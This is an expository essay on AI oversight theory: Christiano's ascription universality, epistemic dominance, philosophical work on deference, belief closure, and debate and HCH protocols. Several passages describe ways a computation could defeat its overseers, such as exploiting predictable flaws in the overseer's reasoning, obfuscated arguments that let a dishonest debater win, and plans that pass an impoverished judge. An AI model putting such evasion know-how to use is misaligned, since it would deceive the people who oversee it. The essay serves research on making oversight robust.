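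Philosophers have looked for constraints that would narrow the choice, and Chalmers identifies two kinds that appear in many theories. According to *information* principles, what a state represents depends on what it correlates with, so a state that reliably occurs when the network sees a cat may represent cats. According to *use* principles, it depends on what the state does, so if amplifying a state makes the network talk about cats, that is also evidence that the state represents cats. The scrambled translation of the vault network satisfies neither principle, because the state it assigns to "the diamond" neither responds to the diamond nor affects what the network does about it. Christiano's primality rule is close to an information principle, and his chess rule is close to a use principle. Chalmers reports that philosophers widely believe neither kind is sufficient. Information principles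 work well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, and use principles often leave several interpretations open.

Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for beliefs inside a language model: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. *Coherence* means roughly that the beliefs fit together logically and obey the laws of probability, so the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1. They expect many structures in a network to satisfy this approximately, a problem much like Putnam's. *Uniformity* means that the model represents truth in the same way across different subjects. If it does, researchers could find the representation by asking about geography and then use it to read the model's beliefs about medicine.

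These criteria follow experiments in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, where Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two existing methods for measuring a language model's beliefs and found that both failed to generalize in very basic ways. They also argued that, for conceptual reasons, such methods are unlikely to work even if language models have beliefs. In their view, we should expect a system to track the truth in many situations because this helps it achieve something else, but whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

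### Is "belief" the right word?

A quick argument that language models have beliefs is that a model that can tell us the capital of France seems to know what it is, and knowledge is a kind of belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) calls this the easiest argument but then sets a stricter standard. A belief is correct only if it is true, so a false belief is defective in a way that other kinds of representation need not be. Some critics deny that language models represent the world at all, on the grounds that developers train them only to predict the next word. Goldstein and Levinstein reject this objection, along with the claim that memorization and shallow shortcuts fully explain what the models do.

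Christiano uses "belief" much more loosely than this, and we might do better to avoid the word. We could instead talk about the information that shapes a computation's actions, without having to decide whether a sorting program has a mind. Let κ be a list of sentences such as "the sky is blue", and write A(κ) = x if a computation A takes action x when it has the information in κ. Several different lists might explain the same action.

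But the equation would still hold if we added irrelevant sentences to κ, so we also have to say that the information *causes* the action. That requires a theory of causation for computations, which may be no easier to find than a theory of belief. The new wording also leaves out information about the processor that the network has registered but doesn't use, even though the engineer would want to know it.

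Chalmers suggests keeping the structure of belief while dropping the assumption that there is a mind. A thermostat may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. He calls these states *generalized propositional attitudes*. His long-term aim is *thought logging*, which means recording as many of an AI's attitudes as possible over time. A log for a chess program might show the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log could be infinitely long, because a system that believes p might also count as believing "p or q" for every q. He therefore suggests recording only the attitudes that are active or important, or letting people search for the ones they want.

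The log records goals separately from judgments because the same content can be either. A system that represents a war might believe that one has started or be trying to start one. If the engineer learns only that her network represents a backdoor in the processor, she doesn't know whether the network has detected a defect or is carrying out a plan.

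## When one set of answers is better informed than another

Universality requires an answering procedure to be better informed than the computation C that it questions. This is hard to define, even once we have ascribed beliefs to both. Counting facts about the world isn't enough, because two systems can have the same data and differ only in what they infer from it. Christiano compares the systems' beliefs rather than their knowledge, because he says he has no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief. He represents each belief as a numerical estimate, which for a yes-or-no question is a probability.

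In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano rejects the simplest definition of "better informed", which requires one system's estimates to be more accurate than another's on every question. He rejects it because no system could satisfy it. Even if the first system has all the second one's information plus one more true fact, that fact will almost certainly make some of its estimates less accurate.

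Suppose an engineer has records of 100 processors. Ten had a backdoor, and eight of those ten had a second clock. Of the 90 clean ones, 12 had a second clock. She and a colleague use these records to estimate the probability that a new processor has a backdoor. He hasn't examined it, so he estimates 0.10. She finds a second clock in it and estimates 8/20, or 0.40. If the processor is in fact clean, her estimate is less accurate than his, even though she knows everything he knows and more.

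Any true fact that doesn't settle everything leaves at least one false possibility open and, by eliminating others, makes it more probable. Here the probability of the false statement "this processor has a second clock and a backdoor" rose from 0.08 to 0.40.

The engineer's method is still better on average. Over all 100 processors, checking for a second clock reduces the average squared error from 0.09 to 0.0675. If we required only better average accuracy, we would have to assign a probability to each case. The engineer can get these probabilities from her records, but nobody has such records for every question about every AI model, so someone would have to choose the probabilities by judgment.

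### Epistemic dominance

Christiano makes that judgment part of the definition. He imagines an observer with her own estimates, written 𝔼, who compares two other sets of estimates, 𝔼¹ and 𝔼². In oversight, 𝔼¹ belongs to the answering procedure, 𝔼² is what some reasonable rule ascribes to C, and the observer is whoever has to decide whether to rely on the procedure. Then 𝔼¹ *dominates* 𝔼² for this observer if

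𝔼[ X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²) ] = 𝔼[ 𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²) ]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ.

X can be any quantity with a value between fixed limits, such as one that is 1 if the processor has a backdoor and 0 if it doesn't. Φ is some fact about the two sets of estimates, and the vertical bar means "given that". The left side is the observer's estimate of X after she learns Φ. The right side is her estimate, after learning the same fact, of 𝔼¹'s estimate of X, which she may not know exactly. The equation requires her two estimates to be equal whatever Φ she learns.

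Suppose she learns that 𝔼¹'s probability of a backdoor is within 0.01 of 0.8, and that 𝔼²'s is within 0.01 of 0.3. The right side must be between 0.79 and 0.81, so the left side must be too. She can't average the two estimates and answer 0.55. If 𝔼²'s estimate had been 0.1 or 0.9, her answer would still have been about 0.8, because she thinks 𝔼¹ already reflects anything useful in 𝔼².

She must give up her own view as well. If she would have said 0.5 before learning anything, she ignores that number once she learns 𝔼¹'s estimate. Her earlier estimate also has to fit with her trust in 𝔼¹. If Φ is always true, the formula becomes 𝔼[X] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X]], so she can say 0.5 today only if that is the average of the estimates she thinks 𝔼¹ might give, for instance if she considers 0.8 and 0.2 equally likely. Christiano admits that this goes beyond his original aim of only comparing 𝔼¹ with 𝔼². He doesn't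 consider it a serious defect, because the definition of universality already requires the observer to trust the procedure.

The observer's trust depends on her understanding of the two systems as well as on the numbers they report. One program might inspect the circuit and report 0.8, while another prints 0.8 for every processor. Both give the same estimate for this processor, but she could reasonably trust only the first.

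### Why Φ has to be "nice"

Christiano wants Φ to be simple to define and "open in the product topology", where each set of beliefs is an infinite table of numbers. Openness means that whenever Φ is true, we can confirm it by reading a finite number of entries to a limited precision. "𝔼¹'s estimate is between 0.79 and 0.81" is open in this sense. "𝔼¹'s estimate is exactly 0.8" is not, because no limited precision could confirm it, and neither is "every estimate in 𝔼¹ is above 0.01", because we would have to read the whole table.

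The restriction is there because X may depend on 𝔼¹ itself. Let X be 1 if 𝔼¹'s estimate of X is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Then no estimate can be right, so an observer who understands the setup can't defer to 𝔼¹ about X.

Restricting Φ alone doesn't remove this paradox, because "𝔼¹'s estimate is below 0.5" is itself a nice property. This suggests that we need to restrict X too. The paradox comes from the sudden jump in X. If we define X as 1 − 𝔼¹[X], which changes smoothly, 𝔼¹ can estimate 0.5 and be correct. Christiano calls continuity the minimum plausible condition for avoiding paradox, but he isn't sure that his formula expresses exactly the right property.

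### Facts that only the observer knows

A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out a simpler problem. Suppose X is a random number that the observer has just thought of. She knows it and 𝔼¹ doesn't, so she can't accept 𝔼¹'s estimate of it. The commenter proposed a weaker condition:

𝔼[ X | 𝔼¹[X] ] = 𝔼[ X | 𝔼¹[X], Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²) ].

The observer no longer has to copy 𝔼¹; she only needs to find that once she knows 𝔼¹'s estimate of X, further facts about the two sets of beliefs don't change her mind about X. If X is a number she picked herself, it passes this test, because she is certain of it throughout.

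The reply was a counterexample in which the observer knows a bit Y that is unavailable to 𝔼¹. 𝔼¹ can estimate two quantities, Z[0] and Z[1], that she can't. The question is about X = Z[Y], so Y determines which of the two matters.

For example, an engineer wants to know how often a processor will overheat in her product. Z[0] is the fraction of days on which it overheats in a case with a fan, and Z[1] is the fraction in a sealed case. The answering procedure estimates these at 0.2 and 0.9. The engineer has decided on a sealed case, so Y = 1, but the procedure doesn't know this and considers both cases equally likely. Its estimate is

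𝔼¹[X] = ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.55.

If the engineer learns and trusts the procedure's estimates of Z[0] and Z[1], her own estimate of X is 0.9. Dominance requires that estimate to equal 0.55, so dominance fails.

The weaker condition fails too. Suppose that before she asks, the engineer thinks the procedure is equally likely to estimate 0.2 for the fan and 0.9 for the sealed case, or the reverse. Both pairs average 0.55, so if she learns only that 𝔼¹[X] = 0.55, she can't tell which pair is right, and her estimate for the sealed case is also 0.55. If she then learns that the procedure's estimate for the sealed case is 0.9, hers rises to 0.9, which violates the condition that the extra fact should not change her estimate.

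The obvious remedy in this example is to tell the procedure about the sealed case. *Reflection and disagreement* (Elga, 2007) describes a form of deference that has the same effect. If you treat an adviser as a "guru", you believe what you expect she would believe if she had your extra evidence. The engineer would then use the procedure's estimate given Y = 1, which is 0.9. Elga applies the idea to your own future self, who may have forgotten something you know now.

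Another option is to defer only on some questions. *Local trust*, a blog post on the philosophy of expertise, observes that we rely on a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about our own schedules. The engineer could defer to the procedure about Z[0] and Z[1] and combine its answers with what she knows about her product. But this drops the requirement that she defer on every X, and she has to know which of her facts are relevant to the question. That is easy when the fact is the choice of case, but harder when it is one of thousands that she has never thought to mention.

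### Experts who doubt themselves

Philosophers who work on deference have developed an idea similar to Christiano's. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen introduced the *reflection principle*. As Spohn (2023) states it, if you suppose that you will have certain probabilities tomorrow, your present probabilities on that supposition should be the same. Spohn adds that the principle is well known to hold only under restrictions.

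Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, apply the principle to experts of any kind. They write P for the expert's probabilities, whatever they turn out to be, and π for the probabilities of the person who defers. Reflection then says

π( · | P = ρ ) = ρ.

On the supposition that the expert has the particular opinions ρ, you adopt ρ as your own.

This is impossible if the expert might be *modest*, meaning less than certain that her own opinions are the expert's. Let ρ be the opinions of such an expert. If you suppose that the statement "the expert's opinions are ρ" is true, your probability for it is 1. But ρ gives that statement a probability below 1, because the expert is modest. You therefore disagree with ρ, and reflection fails.

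Christiano's definition doesn't avoid this result, even though a nice Φ can't specify every entry in an infinite table, because the argument also works with a single entry. Let Q be the statement "𝔼¹'s probability of a backdoor is above 0.5", and let X be 1 if Q is true and 0 if it's false. Suppose the observer learns that Q is true, so that Φ = Q. The left side of the formula is then 1. The right side is her estimate of 𝔼¹[X], which can't exceed 1, so it equals 1 only if she is sure that 𝔼¹ gives Q probability 1. The same argument works for "between 0.79 and 0.81" or any narrower range. Dominance therefore requires the observer to believe that 𝔼¹ describes its own estimates correctly and with certainty, to any finite precision.

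This X jumps from 0 to 1, but allowing only quantities that change smoothly doesn't help either. Let X be 1 when 𝔼¹'s estimate is between 0.79 and 0.81, and let it fall gradually to 0 at 0.78 and 0.82. If the observer learns that the estimate is between 0.79 and 0.81, she knows that X is 1. Dominance then requires 𝔼¹ to be certain that X is 1, and so to know its own estimate to within about 0.01. The restriction on Φ removes only the demand for exact self-knowledge. To remove the demand for approximate self-knowledge as well, we would have to exclude questions about the procedure's own answers.

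### A weaker kind of deference

Few real experts know their own opinions so well, and it is easy to find a modest expert whom we should trust. Suppose an engineer thinks a processor is equally likely to have a backdoor or to be clean. An answering procedure will report a 0.9 probability of a backdoor if there is one and 0.2 if there isn't. The procedure is modest because its uncertainty about the backdoor is also uncertainty about which of the two probabilities it reports. Dorst and colleagues use the same numbers in an abstract example of an expert who deserves deference.

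In this example, the procedure is closer to the truth than the engineer's 0.5 whether or not the processor has a backdoor. So it passes even the test of being more accurate on every question, which is possible here because there are only two possibilities. But it fails the test of dominance. The engineer's estimate is 0.5, while the average of the procedure's possible reports is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.55. And if she sees a report of 0.9, she can be certain there is a backdoor, so her estimate is 1. The procedure is more reliable than its numbers suggest, and an observer who knows this shouldn't copy them.

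Several philosophers have proposed a repair called New Reflection. On the supposition that the expert's opinions are ρ, you adopt the opinions that ρ *would* contain if the expert learned this fact too:

π( · | P = ρ ) = ρ( · | P = ρ ).

New Reflection allows for modesty, but Dorst and colleagues show that it is too weak. Suppose a procedure reports a 0.2 probability of a backdoor when there is one and 0.8 when there isn't. Updating its probabilities on which of the two reports it gave would reveal the truth, so the engineer satisfies New Reflection by adopting the updated probabilities. But the reports themselves are always misleading. If she bet on whichever answer the procedure reported as more likely, gaining 1 when correct and losing 1 when wrong, she would lose every time.

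Dorst and colleagues therefore define deference by decisions. You defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would rather use the expert's probabilities than your own. They call this condition Value and describe it as a preference for giving the expert "power of attorney". They prove that it is equivalent to a condition on estimates, which they call *Total Trust*:

E_π( X | E(X) ≥ t ) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t,

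where E_π is your estimate and E is the expert's. If you learn that the expert's estimate is at least 0.8, yours should be at least 0.8, but it may be higher. They also prove that you satisfy these conditions exactly when you expect the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours by any reasonable measure of accuracy. Their models contain a finite number of possibilities.

| The procedure's estimate (if backdoored, if clean) | Reflection | New Reflection | Total Trust |
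|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2 | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| 0.2, 0.8 | Fails | Holds | Fails |

Total Trust seems to suit oversight better than dominance does, because it is strong enough for Christiano's reward argument. Let X be the difference in true value between two actions, U(a₁) − U(a₂). The overseer's estimate of X is the difference between the rewards she pays, so Total Trust gives

E[ U(a₁) − U(a₂) | r(a₁) − r(a₂) ≥ t ] ≥ t.

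If one processor's reward is at least 0.1 higher than another's, we expect the first to be at least 0.1 more valuable. We don't have to agree with the overseer's exact figures, and she doesn't have to be certain of them herself. To use this condition in place of dominance, we would also have to require that we still trust her whatever we learn about the agent's beliefs, because Total Trust as Dorst and colleagues state it involves only us and the expert.

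However, Total Trust doesn't solve the problem of private facts. The engineer knows she has chosen a sealed case, so she wouldn't let the procedure bet for her on which case she has chosen. She can trust it on questions about processors, but Christiano's definition covers every question. *Local trust* shows that when you defer to an expert on only some questions, trust differs from reflection even if the expert has no self-doubt. In its example, a forecaster reports a 75% chance of rain and you settle on 70%, because you know she is slightly overconfident at that level. You would still rather let her decide how to bet on rain than rely on the estimate you had before hearing her forecast.

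### Whose trust counts?

All these definitions depend on an observer, so the same procedure can be universal for one person and not for another. Christiano might consider a debate universal if he judges it himself. He couldn't say the same of a debate judged by Alice unless he believed she knew everything he knows. Similarly, engineers at Google might conclude that their AI serves its users well, but a user with different beliefs might disagree. The engineers could design the AI to defer to the user on such points, but Christiano says these evaluations have to "bottom out somewhere".

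As with the reward argument, his defense is that we want to remove our own reasons for expecting harm. These include reasons we haven't found yet, because Φ can be any nice fact about what C believes. If learning what the chip-designing network had computed would change our minds about a processor, dominance fails even if we never learn it.

In the comments, Christiano contrasts this with a guarantee that C will probably fail to deceive the procedure. If C is up to something that the procedure can't detect, the observer doesn't treat this as evidence that anything bad will happen. His example is a design that exploits a predictable flaw in the procedure's reasoning, such as excessive optimism about certain activities. A universal procedure would know that C was exploiting its optimism. If it kept reasoning the same way, it would in some sense endorse the result.

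But an observer can also be wrong. Suppose a debate produces an argument that a processor is clean, and the procedure reports a 0.02 probability of a backdoor. The engineer finds the argument so convincing that nothing she could learn about the network's beliefs would change her mind. Both sides of the formula are then 0.02. They would still be 0.02 if 30 of every 100 processors with arguments like this had a backdoor, because the true rate doesn't appear in the formula. Dominance rules out a false argument only if it would stop convincing her once she learned what C believes.

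One way to reduce this danger is to limit what the human judges see. Christiano expects that people who receive arbitrarily complex inputs will probably behave badly, so he imagines restricting each person to a small set of inputs that they can handle reasonably. But people have some knowledge and skills that they can use only on large inputs. An engineer might notice a fault in a circuit when she sees the whole diagram, for example, but not when she sees one component at a time. A procedure made up of people working under such limits lacks knowledge that we have, so it can't be universal from our point of view. We would have to judge it from the point of view of an *impoverished observer*, who lacks that knowledge too.

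A commenter objected that we have no reason to accept the judgment of someone who knows less than we do. Christiano replied with an example. Suppose you learned that if you knew little chemistry, you would expect a certain AI to produce good outcomes. He thinks you should be "pretty happy" to learn this. The AI might cause a chemical disaster that a chemist would have foreseen, but overall you should expect it to be safe.

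This reply is reasonable if the missing knowledge has nothing to do with what the AI is trying to do, but less reassuring if the AI knows chemistry and is looking for plans its overseer will approve. A dangerous plan might then get a high score because nobody with the relevant knowledge was judging it. Christiano doesn't rely much on the example. He says that needing an impoverished observer feels like the result of a deficient definition, and he expects to change the definition before anyone builds a system that satisfies it only from such an observer's point of view. But he sees some appeal in the approach, because a proof that an AI is safe could hardly include everything we know.

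Christiano hopes that a better definition will remove the observer, probably by explaining what makes a belief justified. He notes that philosophers have worked on very similar problems without making enough progress for his purposes, and he sees no obvious way to begin. The work on deference doesn't fill this gap, because Dorst and colleagues connect trust with the accuracy that the deferring person *expects*.

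### Stated beliefs and hidden beliefs

Hubinger describes ascription universality differently in *Nuances with ascription universality*. He treats it as a formal version of honesty or transparency. In his version, a system is universal if its explicit beliefs contain as much information, relative to what we know now, as any other way of ascribing beliefs to it. Geoffrey Irving, then at OpenAI, used the name *belief closure* for a similar property. If S is what a system states and B is what some reasonable rule ascribes to it, we can write the condition as

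𝔼[ X | S ] = 𝔼[ X | S, B ] for every X.

A system has belief closure if, once we know its answers, learning its other beliefs doesn't change our estimates. Suppose a network's answer puts the probability of a backdoor at 0.1, and we accept this. We then examine the network's activations, find that it has detected a backdoor, and raise our estimate to 0.9. The network doesn't have belief closure, because its answer left out what it had detected.

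This condition handles private facts easily. The engineer who has chosen a sealed case can read the procedure's estimates for both cases and work out that the answer is 0.9. It doesn't matter that the procedure doesn't output 0.9, because its estimates give her all the information it has. She also doesn't have to copy its numbers, so the condition allows for modest experts. But it also allows answers that are predictably misleading. If a network always reports 1 minus its true estimate and we know this, its answers contain all its information, although nobody should take them at face value.

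A reader who found the two definitions hard to reconcile posted the question *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?* Hubinger's definition measures the honesty of a single system, while the other compares the knowledge of two. The reader gave the example of a streetlight that turns on when it gets dark, which we can say believes it is dark outside when it is on and light outside when it is off. No other ascription contains more information, so the streetlight satisfies Hubinger's definition, but it would make a useless overseer. The reader guessed that Hubinger's definition might describe the computation being examined, since an overseer who understands everything that such a computation explicitly believes might be able to dominate it.

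Christiano agreed that Hubinger's definition differs from his own. He thought it was probably the better approach in the long run, though a little harder to use in his arguments about oversight.

The two are closer if the answering procedure contains C. We can ascribe beliefs to any part of a computation, so C's beliefs would then count among the procedure's, and belief closure would require the procedure's answers to contain all the information in those beliefs. The streetlight contains no chip-designing network, so we learn nothing about processors from its honesty. If a procedure did contain the network, its answers would have to include the network's information about the backdoor, though the engineer would still need to know how to interpret the answers.

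## One procedure scaled to each computation

No answering procedure of a fixed size can be better informed than every computation because, as *Towards formalizing universality* explains, some computations have arbitrarily sophisticated beliefs. For example, a program that spends a century factoring a large number may find factors that a procedure limited to an hour might miss.

More time doesn't solve the problem. Let A be any fixed procedure that always replies eventually. We can then write a program, D, that does two things:

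1. It runs A on the question "What is the probability that D will print 1?"
2. If A's reply is below 0.5, it prints 1. Otherwise it prints 0.

D prints 1 if A returns 0.3 and 0 if A returns 0.9. Whatever A returns, its estimate is off by at least 0.5. An observer who has read D's code can work out what D will print once she sees A's estimate, so she can't adopt that estimate as her own, and dominance fails. We have already seen this paradox with a quantity whose value depends on someone's estimate of it, and D shows that it can also arise with a question about an ordinary program.

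But D has to run A, so if A takes a million steps, D takes slightly more. A larger procedure with ten million steps can run D to the end and report what it prints. A new version of D could run the larger procedure, but it would take more than ten million steps, and a procedure with a hundred million could run it in turn. D defeats any procedure it has enough steps to run, so the procedure has to grow with the program it is asked about.

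### The definition in full

Christiano therefore defines universality for a family of answering procedures, A[·], which has a member A[C] for every computation C. The definition uses the ideas of the last two sections. We find out what A[C] believes by asking it, we ascribe beliefs to C by every reasonable rule, and we compare the two by epistemic dominance. A family A[·] is *ascription universal*, for a given observer and a given language, if:

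for every computation C, and for every reasonable rule R that ascribes beliefs to C, the answers that A[C] gives in the language dominate the beliefs that R ascribes to C, from the observer's point of view.

Someone has to fix the family before knowing which C will come up. If we required only that *some* good answering procedure exist for each C, the programmer who studied the prime tester would satisfy the definition for that program, and someone would have to invent a new method for every new network.

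The definition sets no limit on the size of A[C], but Christiano is mainly interested in cases where A[C] is only slightly more powerful than C. He compares this to a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program with only a modest slowdown. When a commenter asked how much simpler C has to be, he answered that the target is for HCH (the idealized tree of people) with a budget of kn to dominate HCH with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1, where the budget limits the total work in the tree. He had in mind max-HCH, a version that adds a perfect search.

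A larger tree could always rerun the smaller one and repeat its answer, but this wouldn't be enough, because it also has to match the unstated beliefs that we can ascribe to the smaller tree or to any part of it.

The compute needed for oversight depends on k. If k is 10, questioning a computation of size n takes 10n. Questioning the overseer in the same way takes 100n, and a third layer takes 1,000n. If k is 1.1, the third layer takes only about 1.33n. Christiano hopes for something closer to the second case, in which A[A[C]], the procedure for questioning the procedure, is only slightly larger than A[C].

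### Two senses of "the same procedure"

In what Christiano calls the *idealized* case, A[C] depends only on how complex C is. Two networks of equal complexity get exactly the same answering procedure, even if one designs processors and the other translates poems. The procedure therefore has to work out what the first network has learned without examining that network. The idealized versions manage this, if they do, by assuming perfect optimization. With unlimited computation, they can search through every possible argument or program, including any that would reproduce what the network learned. They then only have to recognize and explain it.

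In the *practical* case, A[C] can also use C as a hint. If C is the training of a neural network, for example, A[C] might be a debate in which the debaters share the network's parameters and activations throughout training. The chip designer and the translator now get different answering procedures, but the same recipe produces both. An engineer who buys a new network has to follow the recipe again but doesn't have to invent anything.

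If an experiment shows that a method has to be retrained for every network, the method can't be universal in the idealized sense, but it could still be universal in the practical sense.

Christiano lists several practical candidates. The debaters, or the agent in max-HCH, could train jointly with C while the people involved look up individual examples in C's training data, or HCH could use interpretability tools, which extract information from a network's internal workings. He thinks none of these is plausibly universal without additional mechanisms. He also doesn't expect a practical version to be universal unless its idealized counterpart is, so he studies the idealized versions first. Even if one of them turns out to be universal, it would still be unclear whether shared parameters or interpretability tools can replace a perfect search.

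### Debate with perfect players

One idealized candidate is a debate in which perfect debaters argue before a human judge, and the length of the debate depends on the complexity of C. Irving and colleagues analyzed such debates by treating the judge as a polynomial-time program, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

The judge can settle harder questions as the debate gets longer. An engineer judging without debaters can answer only questions she can solve in polynomial time, which corresponds to the complexity class P. If one debater can make a statement, the engineer can also confirm any claim that has short, checkable evidence, such as a sequence of signals that opens a backdoor, which corresponds to the class NP. Each further statement adds an *alternation* between "there is" and "every", as in "there is an attack that works against every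 defense". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, she can settle every problem in PSPACE, which includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

Christiano similarly hopes that a debate with n rounds might dominate any beliefs we can ascribe to a fast computation with n − 1 rounds of alternation.

Irving and colleagues also use the example of counting primes. There are 82,025 primes up to 1,048,576, but suppose Alice says 82,026. The debate could require her to state how many primes are in each half of the range. Her two counts have to add up to her total, and the true counts are 43,390 and 38,635, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and they repeat the process on that half. After 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have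 had no wrong count to point to.

The judge in this example tests one number instead of a million. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little of a debate a judge can get away with reading. They use a technique called *cross-examination*. Suppose a circuit of simple logic gates can compute the answer to a question. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob either accepts her record or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. If the circuit has s gates, the judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which gate Bob chose, then three more bits for that gate's output and its two inputs. The number of bits the judge needs, which the paper calls the *debate query complexity* (DQC) of the question f, is therefore at most

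DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3.

For a circuit with a million gates, this comes to about 23 bits, even though Alice's record has a million entries. The judge can't get by with many fewer. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, she has to read at least log₂ n bits, and choosing at random which bits to read can save her at most about three bits.

The main theorem is that a judge can settle a question by reading O(log n) bits exactly when the question is in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of extra advice for each input length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that an input of a million bits requires about 20 queries, ignoring the constant in O(log n). If checking the debate takes a circuit with n² gates, the formula still gives only about 43 bits.

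These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems whether the savings survive with limited debaters and whether they appear in debates between real language models. The theorem also requires everyone to agree in advance on the function that the debate computes. Nobody has written "this processor contains a backdoor" as a circuit of logic gates, so the engineer would have to use her own judgment at some point, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that her judgment is good.

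### When neither debater can find the flaw

To catch Alice's false count of the primes, Bob had to know which half was wrong. A perfect debater always knows this, but a trained network might not. Barnes's problem of obfuscated arguments arises when a debater takes advantage of an opponent who can't tell which part of the argument is wrong.

Nobody is known to have found the two prime factors of RSA-2048, but the Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that such a number is composite without finding its factors. Suppose Alice and Bob have both run the test, but Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible values of its smaller factor into ten ranges and says that no range contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob has a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly. If he does, Alice divides that range into ten more. The smaller factor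 has about 300 digits, so Bob would have to guess correctly about 300 times in a row.

Alice, who claims the number is prime, will almost certainly win, even though both debaters know it is composite. If we treat Alice as the computation C, this is a clear failure of universality, because C has a well-founded belief that the number is composite and the debate produces the opposite answer. Idealized debate avoids this problem, since a perfect Bob could factor the number.

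Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that obfuscated arguments emerged naturally in Barnes's experiments, so the problem isn't confined to contrived examples.

An earlier solution makes Alice write out more of her argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the honest side has the higher expected payoff even if it can use only efficient strategies. But in these debates, debaters can no longer zoom in on one part of an argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that a debater defending a large software change would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

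Their 2025 proposal, *prover-estimator debate*, keeps the zooming but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. At the start, Alice answers the question and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes. Each round then has four steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
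2. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims. He can also say how they are related, for example that exactly one of them is false.
3. A trusted random draw from Bob's probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, which determines whether the current claim is true.
4. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

In the last round, human judgment replaces the random draw. Alice's reward in round k is

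r_k = ρ^(−k) · a · (v − p),

and Bob loses whatever she gains. Here p is Bob's probability for the current claim, and v is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. The value of a is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The number ρ (rho) measures how fragile the argument is. The rounds count down to 0, so if ρ is 4, each round is worth four times as much as the one before. An honest Alice can therefore lose money for several rounds and still come out ahead when Bob finally contradicts either himself or the human judge.

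In the RSA-2048 debate, Bob can say that the number is certainly composite and that exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each claim a probability of 0.9. These estimates agree with each other, so Alice can't win anything by pointing to an inconsistency. She has to choose one claim to pursue, and it is probably true, in which case Bob is wrong by only 0.1. If she repeats the trick, he will be wrong by at most 0.01 in the next round. She would have to know where the factor is to win much more.

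The guarantee for an honest Alice assumes that she can answer every subclaim correctly and that her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρε of being wrong. The claim that a majority of papers support a finding has a ρ of 4 when two thirds of them do. A claim that ten subclaims are all true has a ρ of 10, because any single error overturns it.

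Under these assumptions, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob, where d is the number of levels in the argument. Even without stability, for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob can limit her average reward to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. This Bob needs computing power comparable to Alice's, where what counts as comparable depends on how many subclaims she uses.

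This protects the judge from false arguments but also rejects some true ones. If Alice can show that a processor is safe only by an argument in which every step is essential, Bob can give the conclusion a low probability without penalty. Mathematical proofs often have this form, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could handle such arguments with machine-checked proofs. This is a serious gap for universality, because there may be an excellent reason for a network's conclusion that might not come out in the debate because it doesn't divide into stable parts.

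The proved bound on Bob's computing power also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The method improves most on older forms of debate when ρ is much smaller than q, so it needs more than a few subclaims to be worthwhile. A better proof might reduce the factor, but the current one guarantees efficiency only if q stays small.

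The guarantee is that correct answers earn more on average, so training should tend to favor them. The judge can still be wrong on individual questions. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three additional authors found and corrected. The revised version, dated July 2026, defines stability using the probability that each subclaim is wrong, considered separately, whereas the earlier version used conditional probabilities.

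### Adding search to HCH

In ordinary HCH, the people in the tree have only the ideas that they and the people below them come up with. A network that has tried millions of chip designs may have found a trick that none of them would think of. Christiano's other idealized candidates deal with this by adding a perfect search.

In *max-HCH*, people can use the search as they work. For example, one person might ask for the sequence of signals most likely to make the processor reveal a secret key. The people below score each possible sequence, and the search returns the highest-scoring one. While scoring a sequence, they can start further searches, such as one for the strongest objection to it. This resembles the alternation in debate, because each proposal has to withstand the best objection, and each objection the best reply.

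The last candidate uses a single search for a piece of advice. HCH performs two tasks, called Info and Answer. Info(a, Q) scores how informative a string of text, a, would be for answering the question Q. Answer(Q, a) answers Q with the help of that string. The whole procedure is

a* = argmax_a Info(a, Q)

A[C](Q) = Answer(Q, a*).

The first line tries every string up to a certain length and keeps the one with the highest Info score. The second line answers the question using that string. If Q is whether a processor contains a backdoor, the string might be the sequence of signals that opens the backdoor, along with an explanation of how to check that the sequence works.

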